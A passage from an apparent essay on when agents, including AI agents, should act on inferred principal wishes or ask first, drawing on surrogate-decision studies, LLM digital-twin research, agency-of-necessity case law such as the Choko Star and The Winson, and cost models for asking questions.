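*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a crude rule based on American opinion surveys. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. It used no information about the individual patient, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than the earlier 68%,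 probably because this comparison used easier scenarios.

High accuracy can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted correctly for 192 patients, or 96%. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have been slightly more accurate. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

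Surrogates may make mistakes partly because their own wishes influence their decisions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It suggests that differences in attitudes to risk may explain some of the mistakes.

These results do not transfer directly to commerce, because a broker can consult letters and past sales, and a client's views on price are probably easier to predict than a patient's views on life in a coma. Still, the surrogates were wrong about a third of the time, even though they were mostly close relatives with no obvious reason to answer carelessly.

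### How well language models predict individuals

A language model can read far more about a person than a broker can remember. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much this helps. They built "digital twins" by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the twins and the people. Their 19 studies covered 164 outcomes and 1,784 people. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale.

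| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers barely changed accuracy. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower than others. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197 squared).

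A twin can reproduce people's average behaviour without matching the individual it models. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12 behavioural experiments with twins from the same project. One experiment tested whether the wording of a choice changes what people choose. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations against 0.76 for people. But after removing the average effect, the correlation between each twin and its own human was 0.003. Newer models did better on some measures but did not reliably fix this. Likewise, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that a low average error does not prove that a model has captured the individual, though GPT-4 did so in some cases.

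Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested a task closer to an agent's actual job. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then make 13 more choices. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, matched 74% of the later choices when it saw a person's earlier ones, 71% when it had the written instructions, and 65% when it had no information about the person. GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

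The agent's accuracy varied widely with the difficulty of the question. Based on earlier choices, it matched 99% of answers to easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, and 69% of answers to hard ones. A standard economic model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same choices, matched 75% overall. This suggests that the answers are hard to predict partly because of the people themselves, whose choices may not follow a stable pattern.

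Both the medical and the AI studies suggest that an agent predicts its principal's wishes best when nearly all principals would want the same thing. Nearly all would agree on what to do about the fallen sale board, but not on whether to sell half the estate.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to language models that predict a patient's wishes from the patient's digital records. If the records contain evidence of those wishes, people can examine it directly. If they don't, the model produces a plausible answer that rests at best on what similar people want. The objection seems too strong where the evidence lies in many small choices that no one could easily sum up. Still, it suggests that an agent about to act on inferred wishes would do well to check whether it can point to a letter or past decision that supports the inference.

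### Knowing when a prediction is unreliable

An agent that is bad at predicting what its principal would want can still do good work if it recognises its weak predictions and asks. But familiarity can increase confidence without increasing accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites earlier research in which surrogates who had discussed a patient's wishes were less likely to answer "I don't know" but may not have been significantly more accurate.

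*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models notice when someone's stated preferences leave a question open. Suppose a grower ranks saving her cherries first, her pears second and her apples third. An agent that can save either the cherries alone or both the pears and the apples can't tell from this ranking which she would prefer. On questions of this form, all four models in the study almost always chose the set with the top-ranked item, even when the alternative contained twenty items. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

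Letting the models write code did not help with these comparisons, because the models built the assumption into their programs. Offering "not enough information" as an answer worked better on some tasks, but it also led one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose that answer when the preferences did determine the answer.

There is evidence that models have some sense of their own reliability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o made more errors when its confidence was low, and that confidence predicted when it would decline to answer about ten times as strongly as other factors did. This sense of reliability is useful when the model may not know a fact. The grower's ranking is a different problem, because the model has all the information there is and must recognize that no answer follows from it.

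Principals are not much better at judging which predictions to trust. Ellis and Huang's participants also had to choose between the agent that used their past choices and the one that used their instructions. When the two differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

### The patrol and the enemy general

Even an agent that is excellent at predicting what its principal would want can lack a crucial fact. In an example of DeMott's, a patrol captures an enemy general while its own side is holding secret peace talks. Everything the patrol knows suggests that its superiors would be delighted, but the capture may wreck the talks.

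The patrol's prediction failed because the commanders knew about the talks and the patrol did not. A better understanding of the commanders' characters would not have helped. The commanders could hardly have told every patrol about the talks and still kept them secret. The patrol also had no sign that it was missing information, so it could not tell from its own confidence that the prediction was wrong.

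The patrol may still have had authority. Under Section 2.02, authority depends on the circumstances of which the agent has notice, and the patrol had no notice of the talks. An agent can therefore act within its authority and still lose something valuable by not asking. Asking may mean losing the general. But if the patrol can follow him at a distance while it radios headquarters, it risks little by asking, and the commanders can still choose what to do.

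Commercial principals also have secrets. The grower may have agreed on Friday to sell the whole crop to a supermarket, or may be about to drop the label whose reputation she used to protect. The agents cannot list everything she might know, but they can recognise that owners often have private plans about decisions such as selling a business or settling a lawsuit, but not about replacing a light bulb.

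### Whether only the result matters

Suppose a shareholder has voted for the board's candidates every year. A broker who casts her vote for them again without asking has probably produced the result she wanted, but she may still object that the decision was hers to make. Asking also gives a principal a chance to reconsider, and the broker cannot tell from the shareholder's past votes whether she would have changed her mind this year.

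Medical researchers have not settled whether patients care more about which decisions get made or about who makes them, and Shalowitz and colleagues call for research on the question. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates about software that predicts a patient's wishes. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates should decide how treatment decisions are made. The principals here are the patients, however, and according to the study, they strongly supported such software in earlier research.

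Many principals prefer not to decide, like Georgia, who would rather leave the meat to Kent. The premise that only the result matters is usually true for groceries but often false for votes, gifts and family land.

### Asking when approval seems certain

Legal texts disagree about whether an agent must ask the principal when it feels sure of the answer and could easily check. Suppose a grower tells a cold store to send her pears on Tuesday with a named haulier. On Sunday, another haulier offers to do it for half the price. The store's agents know that she chose the first haulier only because it was the cheapest, and they could easily reach her by phone.

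Under section 2.02, the agents could argue that she meant them to use the cheapest haulier, so they have authority to book the new one. A court might reply that she named a haulier, and that this instruction is too clear to be read that way. But the section does give agents authority to act on a reasonable inference without asking the principal first. Under section 665 of the German code and article 397 of the Swiss code, the agents would have to contact her first, however sure they were.

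One argument for the German and Swiss rule is that people and models often mispredict what someone else would want and are poor at recognising when they have done so. The grower may, for example, have quarrelled with the second haulier years ago without the store knowing. The grower's order is also evidence against the agent's guess. Compliance with the rule is easy to check, because a telephone record shows whether someone called, while nobody can easily verify what an agent assumed. The rule also protects the grower if the second haulier has offered the store a commission.

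The American rule is more practical for everyday work. Almost any instruction takes some inference to carry out, and an agent with no authority to act on reasonable inferences would have to ask the principal even about buying petrol. Hauliers and other outsiders also need to know at once whether a booking binds the principal. If the instructions were loosely worded, it seems fair that the principal should bear the risk of a reasonable reading, since the principal could have worded them better.

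The two rules conflict less than they appear to, because Section 2.02 determines whether the agent has authority, while the German and Swiss provisions govern what the agent owes the principal. These questions are separate in German law, so an agent can bind the principal to a contract and still owe damages for not asking first. American law may sometimes reach a similar result, because Section 2.02 requires the agent's understanding to be reasonable in context, and the context arguably includes the chance to make a free telephone call.

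The German and Swiss rule seems better for departures from an express order whenever the agent can easily ask, so the store should call the grower about the haulier. The American rule fits better for gaps in the instructions, where the agent overrides nothing the principal said, as long as the agent has real evidence of the principal's wishes or principals hardly differ on the matter.

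## Emergencies in which the principal cannot be asked in time

An agent with no instructions and no good evidence of the principal's wishes may have to decide whether to sell goods that will spoil before the principal can reply. English law covers a few such cases with agency of necessity, which is legal authority to act for another person in an emergency without their consent.

In *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, Vollans traces the doctrine to shipmasters in foreign ports who ran short of money and could not get instructions quickly. Courts let them borrow against the ship or its cargo, or sell some of the cargo, to continue the voyage. The cargo owners had never appointed the master to act for them and had only paid the shipowner to carry their goods.

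The doctrine has strict conditions because it is an exception in a legal system that rarely makes people pay for help they did not request. Lord Justice Bowen said in 1886 that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs", and the UK Supreme Court repeated the passage in *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012).

### The four conditions

A convenient list of them appears in the Court of Appeal's *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990), a case that lawyers know by the name of the ship, the *Choko Star*. In May 1986 the ship ran aground in the River Parana in Argentina with soya beans and sunseeds for Italy. The master signed a standard salvage contract on behalf of both ship and cargo, and the salvors refloated her. The cargo owners argued that he had no authority to sign for them. Both sides accepted that a master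 can bind cargo owners to a salvage contract as an agent of necessity if:

1. salvage help is necessary;
2. the master has no reasonably practical way to reach the cargo owners or to get instructions from them;
3. the master acts in good faith in the interests of the cargo; and
4. the particular contract is a reasonable one to make.

The court rejected the salvors' wider rule, which would have let a master sign any reasonable salvage contract without asking the cargo owners, even with plenty of time and a representative of the owners on board. Lord Justice Parker imagined two cargo owners who, if asked, could have named experienced local salvors willing to do the job cheaply. He thought neither would have agreed in advance that the master need not ask. The court left open whether this master could have reached the owners, because it had heard no evidence about it.

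### A horse, some tomatoes and a store of furs

In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived late at night at Sandy station with nobody to meet it, and the railway company put it in a livery stable. Its owner, Mr Swaffield, did not collect it the next morning, and would give instructions only if the company accepted responsibility for keeping and delivering it. After four months the company took the horse to his farm, sued for the stable charges and won. Chief Baron Kelly said the company's only alternative had been to leave the horse at the station or on the road, where it would have been a danger to itself and to others.

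Textbooks such as Thomson Reuters' *Law of Agency* use the horse case as their standard example of agency of necessity, but the UK Supreme Court found "no emergency and no agency" in the facts. On its reading, the company could charge the owner for looking after the horse because it still had to do so once the journey was over. The court seems right that there was no emergency, since the owner was arguing with the company about the horse and so could be reached. The case is still useful for how it defines "necessary", which is that the person holding the property has no reasonable alternative.

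LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* (2021), a student essay, summarises *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a case decided on the need to communicate with the owner. A railway company was carrying tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London. Bad weather delayed the ship for three days, and a strike at Weymouth added two more days. Some of the tomatoes had gone bad, so the company sold the load without telling the owner. It had to pay damages because it could have asked him for instructions when the ship reached Weymouth. He might well have told it to sell, but the decision was his.

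In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924), a London firm had agreed to keep furs until the First World War ended for a Romanian buyer who had largely paid for them. The German occupation of Romania then cut off all contact, so the firm could not ask the buyer what to do. It sold the furs, although they were rising in value and the buyer was content to wait. LawTeacher reports that the court found neither necessity nor good faith. The same essay cites two cases from the 1940s in which people sold someone else's furniture or car when there was no urgency. Anyone who sells goods just because they are a nuisance to keep may have to compensate the owner.

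The fourth condition covers the choice between alternatives as well as the terms of the contract. In the *Choko Star* litigation, the trial judge thought the standard salvage form reasonable in itself, but said that signing it might still have been unreasonable if the master could have got better terms elsewhere. The cargo owners separately sued the shipowner, complaining that the master had hired European salvors who had no men or equipment in Argentina and little experience of the river.

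### The wheat at Manila

In two of these cases the person in charge of the goods sold them and lost in court, while the railway company that stabled the horse won. *The Winson* helps explain the difference. According to the House of Lords' *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981), a ship carrying wheat to India struck a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975. Salvors took 15,429 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and stored it in a warehouse and a moored ship, because it would have deteriorated quickly in the open. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *China Pacific S.A. v. Food Corporation of India (The Winson)* records that the salvors asked the cargo owner on 25 February to take delivery. The owner knew where the wheat was but did not reply, and later refused to pay $110,982 of the storage costs.

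The cargo owner argued that the salvors could not claim as agents of necessity because it had been reachable throughout. Lord Diplock answered that agency of necessity, with all its conditions, governs whether someone may sign a contract that binds the owner to an outsider. Whether someone looking after the goods can recover reasonable expenses from the owner is a matter of bailment, the law on holding property that belongs to another. For that, it was enough that the owner knew of the situation and gave no instructions, so the salvors recovered their expenses.

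The salvors had also hired the storage in their own name, so they never needed authority to bind the owner. An agent taking a holding action can do the same by paying the warehouse, stable or repair firm itself and claiming the cost later. The owner stays free to decide what happens to the goods, and the agent bears the risk that the claim will fail.

An agent that would have done the same thing to save its own property has a weaker claim to have acted for the principal. The *Mangola* left Sydney for Singapore in December 1941 with flour and other goods, but got only as far as Batavia, now Jakarta. In February 1942, as Japanese forces closed in, the master sailed back to Australia. The shipping company charged the flour's owner for the return voyage, arguing that the master had been the owner's agent of necessity. In the High Court of Australia's *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie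 Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), four of the five judges rejected the charge because the master had made the voyage for the safety of ship and cargo together, not to preserve the flour.

### Whether a slow principal counts as out of reach

In *The Hamburg* (1863), a Privy Council case that the Court of Appeal quotes at length, Lord Kingsdown said a ship's master must at least try to consult the cargo owner if he can reasonably expect a reply "within a time not inconvenient" in the circumstances. Asking was plainly required if the cargo had a single known owner living near the port, communication was quick and reliable, the cargo would keep, and the loan was large. If all of these conditions were reversed, the master did not have to ask. Cases in between depended on their facts.

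On this test, whether a principal is within reach depends on the deadline, and a principal who was out of reach can become reachable later. Lord Kingsdown based the master's authority on the owners having no means of expressing their wishes. An agent that had to act alone at noon should therefore consult the owner about anything still undecided if the owner can be reached by evening.

The telegraph made the exception apply less often, but the test stayed the same. The Privy Council had already held in *The Bonaparte* (1853), a decade before *The Hamburg*, that a master should have contacted the cargo owner, given the distance between Sweden and England and the time the ship's repairs took. Once cables linked the main ports, far fewer losses would occur before a reply could arrive. In 1873 an Admiralty judge described the duty to communicate as one at which the English courts had "slowly but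 steadily arrived".

Later inventions such as radio have only partly solved this problem. The master of the *Mangola* was not allowed to use his radio, and a naval officer at Batavia wrongly told him that private messages were not being accepted. His ship also carried goods for more than a hundred owners. Lord Justice Parker thought in 1990 that in very many salvage cases the master would have no time to consult the cargo owners "even in modern conditions", and might not know who they were.

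Vollans argues that the main obstacle to agency of necessity today is the strict test of what is necessary, not the ease of reaching the principal by telephone or email. This is convincing for goods like the furs, whose sale failed the test even though no message could get through. It is less convincing for perishable goods with one known owner, such as the tomatoes, because a telephone call to the grower would have been enough to get instructions.

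### Emergency rules in statutes

Section 189 of the Indian Contract Act, as reproduced in Trans-Lex's *The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, lets someone who is already an agent protect the principal from loss in an emergency by doing whatever a person of ordinary prudence would do "in his own case". The section does not mention asking the principal, but section 214 requires an agent to try to get instructions in cases of difficulty, which presumably include emergencies.

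Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) goes further by letting an agent disobey an express order when doing so is "clearly for the interest" of the principal and there is too little time to communicate. The benefit must be clear, so an agent told not to sell must obey if a sale might leave the principal worse off. The code's history note lists as counterparts section 2320 of the California Civil Code and a section of the nineteenth-century model code drafted by the New York lawyer David Dudley Field.

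The German Civil Code's rules on *Agency without specific authorisation* cover people who act for someone without any instructions, such as a neighbour who sees water running out under an absent owner's door. Under section 677, the neighbour must act as the owner's interests require, in view of the owner's actual or presumed wishes. Section 681 requires the neighbour to notify the owner as soon as feasible and then wait for a decision, unless waiting is dangerous. So the neighbour may turn off the water at once, but should leave the choice of a new floor to the owner. Section 665 makes the same exception to the duty to wait for agents who want to depart from their instructions.

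Under section 680 of the code, someone trying to avert danger is liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence. But under section 678, someone who should have realised that the owner did not want help must pay for the resulting damage, even if they did the work carefully. Section 679 overrides the owner's objection in a few cases, such as when the owner would otherwise not perform a publicly important duty in time. Securing a loose chimney above a busy street might qualify.

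The Indian and German texts could lead to different results for the fruit grower who has twice refused discount offers to protect her label. A person of ordinary prudence would probably sell fruit that was about to rot, so the Indian section seems to allow a sale. The German rule is based on her own wishes, and her two refusals count against selling. The German approach is closer to the American rule on inferred wishes. It also seems better where the agent knows the principal well, since an emergency is no reason to ignore what she has said. An agent holding a stranger's goods may have only ordinary prudence as a guide.

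### Authority fixed in advance

Vollans describes a practical defect in agency of necessity. The outsider who makes the contract, such as a salvor, cannot know whether the master tried to reach the cargo owners, and cannot safely take the master's word for it. The salvors in the *Choko Star* case said that this put them in an impossible position and might make them reluctant to help. The judges had some sympathy, but thought that a court should not change the rule. The journal comment *Salvaging the Law of Agency* described a conflict between legal principle and commercial need, in which principle had won "for the time being".

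It did not prevail for long. Article 6(2) of the 1989 Salvage Convention, which later became part of UK law, authorizes the master to make salvage contracts for the shipowner, and either the master or the shipowner to make them for the owners of property on board. Martin Hall explains on Conventus Law that this removes the need to prove agency of necessity, so no one has to show that the owners were out of reach.

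The convention protects cargo owners afterwards instead. Under article 7, a contract can be annulled or modified if someone agreed to unfair terms under undue influence or the influence of danger, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the work. The usual contract, Lloyd's Open Form, also leaves little to bargain over during the emergency, because arbitrators in London set the salvor's reward later, and only if the rescue succeeds.

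Cargo owners lost the right to be asked, including the two in Lord Justice Parker's example, who knew of cheap local salvors. That trade-off makes sense for salvage, where the emergencies are much alike, nearly every owner wants the goods saved, and a tribunal can set a fair price later. It would work badly for sales, because a tribunal cannot give the owner back the furs. The article therefore covers only salvage contracts.

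Private principals can make similar arrangements with a standing instruction, a rule given in advance for a whole class of cases. The fruit owners could tell the cold store that if the cooling fails, it may spend up to £5,000 on emergency refrigeration, but may sell the fruit without asking only if it would otherwise be lost.

### Agents that act in seconds

Lord Kingsdown's test compares the time a reply takes with the time the circumstances allow. The agent's own speed is irrelevant, so an AI agent that can make a decision in a second should still wait hours for its principal's reply if there is time. If the fruit will last ten hours and the owner usually answers in three, the agent should wait, because its speed does not affect how quickly the fruit spoils.

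Some losses happen so quickly that the agent may not have time even for a telephone call, such as when an intruder is copying customer records from a server. The agent can disconnect the server, which somebody can reverse in a few minutes, but it would need a much stronger reason to wipe the server.

The master of the *Mangola* could hardly have consulted a hundred owners in wartime, but an AI agent with a hundred owners' telephone numbers can message them all at once and sort the replies as they arrive. Whatever the software's legal status, the company that runs it will find it difficult to argue that asking was impracticable if the system could have sent the question in a second.

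Good faith is harder to apply because it is unclear whether software has motives in the relevant sense. A court could instead look at whose interests the decision served and what goals the company gave the system. An agent set to keep the store's shelves free might sell slow-moving fruit at the first sign of trouble, which would look much like the sale of the furs.

### Urgency that the agent created

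Suppose the cold store's agents saw the temperature rising on Thursday, told nobody, and by Saturday had two hours left. The tomato case suggests that lack of time would not excuse their failure to ask. The railway company lost because it could have asked when the ship reached Weymouth, even if asking was no longer practicable by the time it decided to sell.

Delay counts against an agent only if it is the agent's fault. The *Mangola* lay at Batavia for eleven days before the master gave up hope of unloading there. Chief Justice Latham, who dissented on the result, thought the master did not need to contact the owners during that time, because the contract already allowed him to unload at Batavia and he had no question to ask them yet.

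The 2012 case in the UK Supreme Court may seem to favour agents who cause their own difficulties. The owners of a tanker, the *Kos*, withdrew it from hire because the charterers had missed a payment. Market rates were much higher at the time. The charterers' oil was already on board, and the ship was stuck for 2.64 days until they took the oil back. The charterers argued that the owners' own choice had caused the delay. The court called that choice "morally and legally neutral" and awarded the owners the market rate. According to *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 7KBW, the owners could also recover under the law of bailment, although they had caused the situation themselves.

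But those owners were using a contractual right and claiming payment for their ship. They had not sold the oil or signed anything for the charterers. The judgment is therefore little help to an agent who neglects to ask and then claims authority to sell.

Such an agent should still save the goods if it can, because letting them rot would add to the harm. It may then have to bear the cost of its earlier silence. The same reasoning could apply to a company that runs AI agents all weekend but never collects its customers' emergency phone numbers, or to an agent that accepts a buyer's one-hour deadline without trying to extend it.

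### Three versions of the cold-store case

It is ten o'clock on Saturday morning and the cooling has weakened. A buyer offers £60,000 for one grower's fruit, which would normally fetch £100,000. Loading takes 45 minutes. A repair firm can come at two that afternoon.

The fruit will be worthless by noon, two hours from now, so the agents have until 11.15 to decide. They should immediately message and ring the grower, move the fruit to the coldest room, look for a refrigerated lorry and press the buyer for a better price. If none of this has worked by 11.15, a sale meets the four conditions. The loss is certain, the grower cannot answer in time, and £60,000 is better than nothing. The agents should sell only the fruit that would spoil, and not to the company's own juice factory. They should not sell if they know the grower's insurance would pay her more for spoiled fruit than the buyer offers.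 Her earlier refusals of discounts would also make a sale risky.

**Two days to spoilage.** The fruit will last until ten on Monday morning, so the decision can wait until 9.15. The engineer comes on Saturday afternoon and may solve the problem. Even if the grower doesn't read her messages until nine on Monday, she will have fifteen minutes to decide, and the agents can ring her all weekend. Because she can still be reached in time, selling on Saturday would be much like the sale of the tomatoes. If the repair fails, the agents could hire refrigerated lorries for, say, £3,000, whereas selling would cost her £40,000. The store would probably have to pay for the lorries, because the grower already pays it to keep the fruit cold. The agents should also ask the buyer to have a lorry ready on Monday morning.

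**An owner who has been asked and stays silent.** Suppose the grower opened the message at noon on Saturday and has not replied. *The Winson* supports the agents if they keep preserving the fruit, and may let them recover expenses that their contract does not already cover. It does not give them authority to sell, because Lord Diplock confined his remark about silence to expenses. The grower's silence may mean that she is still deciding, or that she assumes the store will not sell without her consent.

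At 9.15 on Monday, the repair has failed and no lorries are available, so the agents have a better argument for selling. The second condition in the *Choko Star* case is met if it is not practicable to communicate with the owners "or to obtain their instructions". The agents have communicated with the grower but cannot get instructions from her. Neither the *Choko Star* case nor *The Winson* decides whether an owner's deliberate silence is enough to justify a sale. It should not be enough before the goods are about to perish, but at that point it probably should be, because otherwise an owner could leave the agents with no lawful choice but to let the goods rot.

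### From holding action to report

A careful agent would proceed roughly in this order, though software can take the first three steps almost at once:

1. Estimate when the loss will happen, and from that the last moment at which a decision would still help.
2. Take the cheapest holding action that somebody can undo, in its own or its operator's name if possible.
3. Ask the principal by every available route, giving the facts, the options and that last moment.
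4. Use the remaining time to keep asking and to look for better alternatives. An early silence is not a reason to act early.
5. If no answer comes, do the least that will prevent the loss, in the way the principal would most likely choose.
6. Report at once, and leave every remaining decision to the principal.

An agent that is unsure of its estimate in the first step should update it as it learns more. If the fruit is warming more slowly than the agent expected, the grower has longer to reply.

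The agent's report should explain what happened, when the agent noticed, whom it tried to reach and when, what other options it considered, what it did, and what remains to be decided. It should describe the attempts at contact with particular care. In an earlier lawsuit over the *Mangola*'s voyage, Chief Justice Jordan of New South Wales held that a more diligent master would have obtained instructions. In the flour case, with fuller evidence about communications at Batavia, he found it ludicrous to suggest that the master should have waited for the owners' wishes before running for shelter.

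The agent must also report while the principal can still use the information. The *Mangola* reached Fremantle on 2 March 1942 and left for Sydney on 5 March, the day the company told the flour's owner that the cargo was on its way back. By then the owner could no longer have it unloaded at Fremantle. If the cold store's agents sell part of the grower's fruit at 11.15, they should tell her by 11.20 so she can decide what to do with the rest.

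## What asking costs when thousands of decisions need it

The cold store's agents had one grower to call about £100,000 worth of fruit, so the burden of asking hardly mattered. It matters much more in an AI-run organisation, where AI agents make most operating decisions for human owners or superiors. Its agents may face thousands of decisions a day that their instructions don't cover, most of them over small sums, and only a few people can answer their questions. The legal tests depend on doubt, importance and time, but don't quantify them.

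### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the loss that it expects an answer to avert is greater than the cost of asking:

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *d*

- *p* is the probability that the agent's best guess at the principal's wishes is wrong.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong guess, including the cost of putting right whatever somebody can still put right.
- *r* is the probability that asking would correct a wrong guess. The principal has to answer in time, and the answer has to be right.
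- *c* is the cost of the attention that the question takes.
- *d* is the cost of delay while the agent waits. It is zero if nothing gets worse in the meantime.

The left-hand side is a simple version of what decision theorists call the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it as the best outcome the agent can expect with the answer, minus the best it can expect without it. So a question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

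Suppose AI agents run a mail-order firm and meet 2,000 gaps in their instructions a day. A person who earns $80 an hour takes three minutes to answer a question, so each question costs $4. Asking about every gap would take 100 hours of that work and cost $8,000 a day. Suppose also that the agents guess wrong 2% of the time, that answers are always right and prompt (*r* = 1), and that waiting costs nothing (*d* = 0).

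| Loss from a wrong guess | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1 | $4 | Act |
| $200 | $4 | $4 | Either |
| $5,000 | $100 | $4 | Ask |

If a wrong guess would cost $5,000 in 100 of the gaps and $50 in the other 1,900, guessing every time loses an average of $11,900 a day, while asking every time costs $8,000. Asking only about the 100 expensive gaps brings the total down to $2,300, with $400 in wages and an expected loss of $1,900 from guessing in the rest. But if waiting for an answer in one of the expensive gaps would cost the firm $150 in lost business, the agent should act without asking, because guessing there loses only $100 on average.

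The 2% error rate is the least reliable number here, because agents that never ask get no feedback on how often they are wrong. For $80 a day, the firm could have a person review 20 randomly chosen decisions that were made without asking. After 50 days, the person would have reviewed 1,000 decisions, and about 20 should be wrong if the estimate is right.

### When many decisions share one guess

Now suppose that all 2,000 gaps concern the same question, whether to accept returns of opened goods. The agents run on the same model with the same instructions, so they will probably all guess the same way. Each wrong decision costs $50, and no agent considering only its own customer would spend $4 to avoid an expected loss of $1.

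But if the shared guess is wrong, the firm makes the mistake 2,000 times and loses $100,000 in a day. A single $4 question would prevent that loss. The chance of a wrong guess is still 2%, so the question averts an expected loss of $2,000, or 500 times its cost.

If the agents' mistakes were independent, the expected loss would also be $2,000 a day, from about 40 scattered errors. Preventing them would take 2,000 questions and cost $8,000. A shared guess can lose more on a bad day but is far cheaper to check, provided that a person or some part of the system compares the agents' questions with each other. Grouping questions too freely is also risky, because an answer about opened headphones may be wrong for opened medicines.

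### Several agents and one person

The $4 price is right only if someone is always free to answer. One person can answer 160 three-minute questions in an eight-hour day. If the agents have 300 questions worth $100 each that day, they should not ask one worth $60, even though answering it costs only $4 in wages, because a question worth $100 would then go unanswered.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this competition for attention. In its running example, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase and each lacking one fact, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The fact may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can search the records, work on parts of the task that don't depend on the fact, or send the manager a question. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per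 period. An agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the fact first.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. An agent that has finished its other work therefore only needs to count its failed searches and compare the count with two thresholds, the number after which it should ask and the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply.

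A numerical example from the same work shows how the thresholds behave. There is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. A search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, and each period of delay costs 1. The manager is available in half of all periods, so the average wait is two periods and an answer costs 3 in total. The first search has a 30% chance of success, so it saves 0.9 on average, well above its cost. After four failures, the chance of success is about 4.3% and another search still saves slightly more than it costs, but after five failures it would save less than it costs.

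When the agent should ask depends on how much the question interrupts the manager. If the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If the penalty is 3, it should ask after one failure, and if the penalty is 60, after six failures. The agent may therefore do best to ask long before it gives up searching, or only after searching longer than it would have with a question already pending.

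An agent with other work left can also do better by asking sooner, because the manager may answer while the agent does that work. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses human attention.

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own urgency and the chance of finding its answer elsewhere can always give a manager the best order for answering questions. In their counterexample, task A is urgent and its fact is 75% likely to be in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its fact is 10% likely to be there. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If task C is added, which is the least urgent but which only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. If the manager answers B first, A's fact will probably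 be found in the records in the meantime, leaving the manager free for C. The best order of A and B changes though neither task has changed, so a score based on each task alone cannot be right in both cases.

Finding the exact best order takes too much computation when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which approximates it. The policy starts by calculating the exact expected loss for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the manager. Subtracting the two single-task losses from the pair's loss gives the extra loss from sharing. Suppose two stalled purchases lose 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is in half the time. The less urgent purchase waits two extra periods on average, so the extra loss is 2. The policy adds up the single-task losses and the extra losses for all pairs, takes the step with the lowest estimated total,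 and repeats the calculation in the next period.

On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, the policy's total cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. In simulations with up to 48 tasks, taking account of how questions delay each other mattered more as the number of tasks grew, reducing cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. In a trial with real language-model agents, the reduction was 11.2% when the manager had limited availability and searching was expensive, though it varied widely across only ten sets of tasks. There was little or no reduction when the manager was always available.

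Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess. The second assumption rules out the mail-order firm's choice between asking and risking a $50 mistake, so their policy is most useful for ordering questions after the agents have decided which ones are worth asking.

### Acting first and correcting later

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for agents that can guess what a user means. A language model lists several possible meanings and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how good its response would be after each answer. The method subtracts a penalty for making the user read and reply. The agent asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting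 now.

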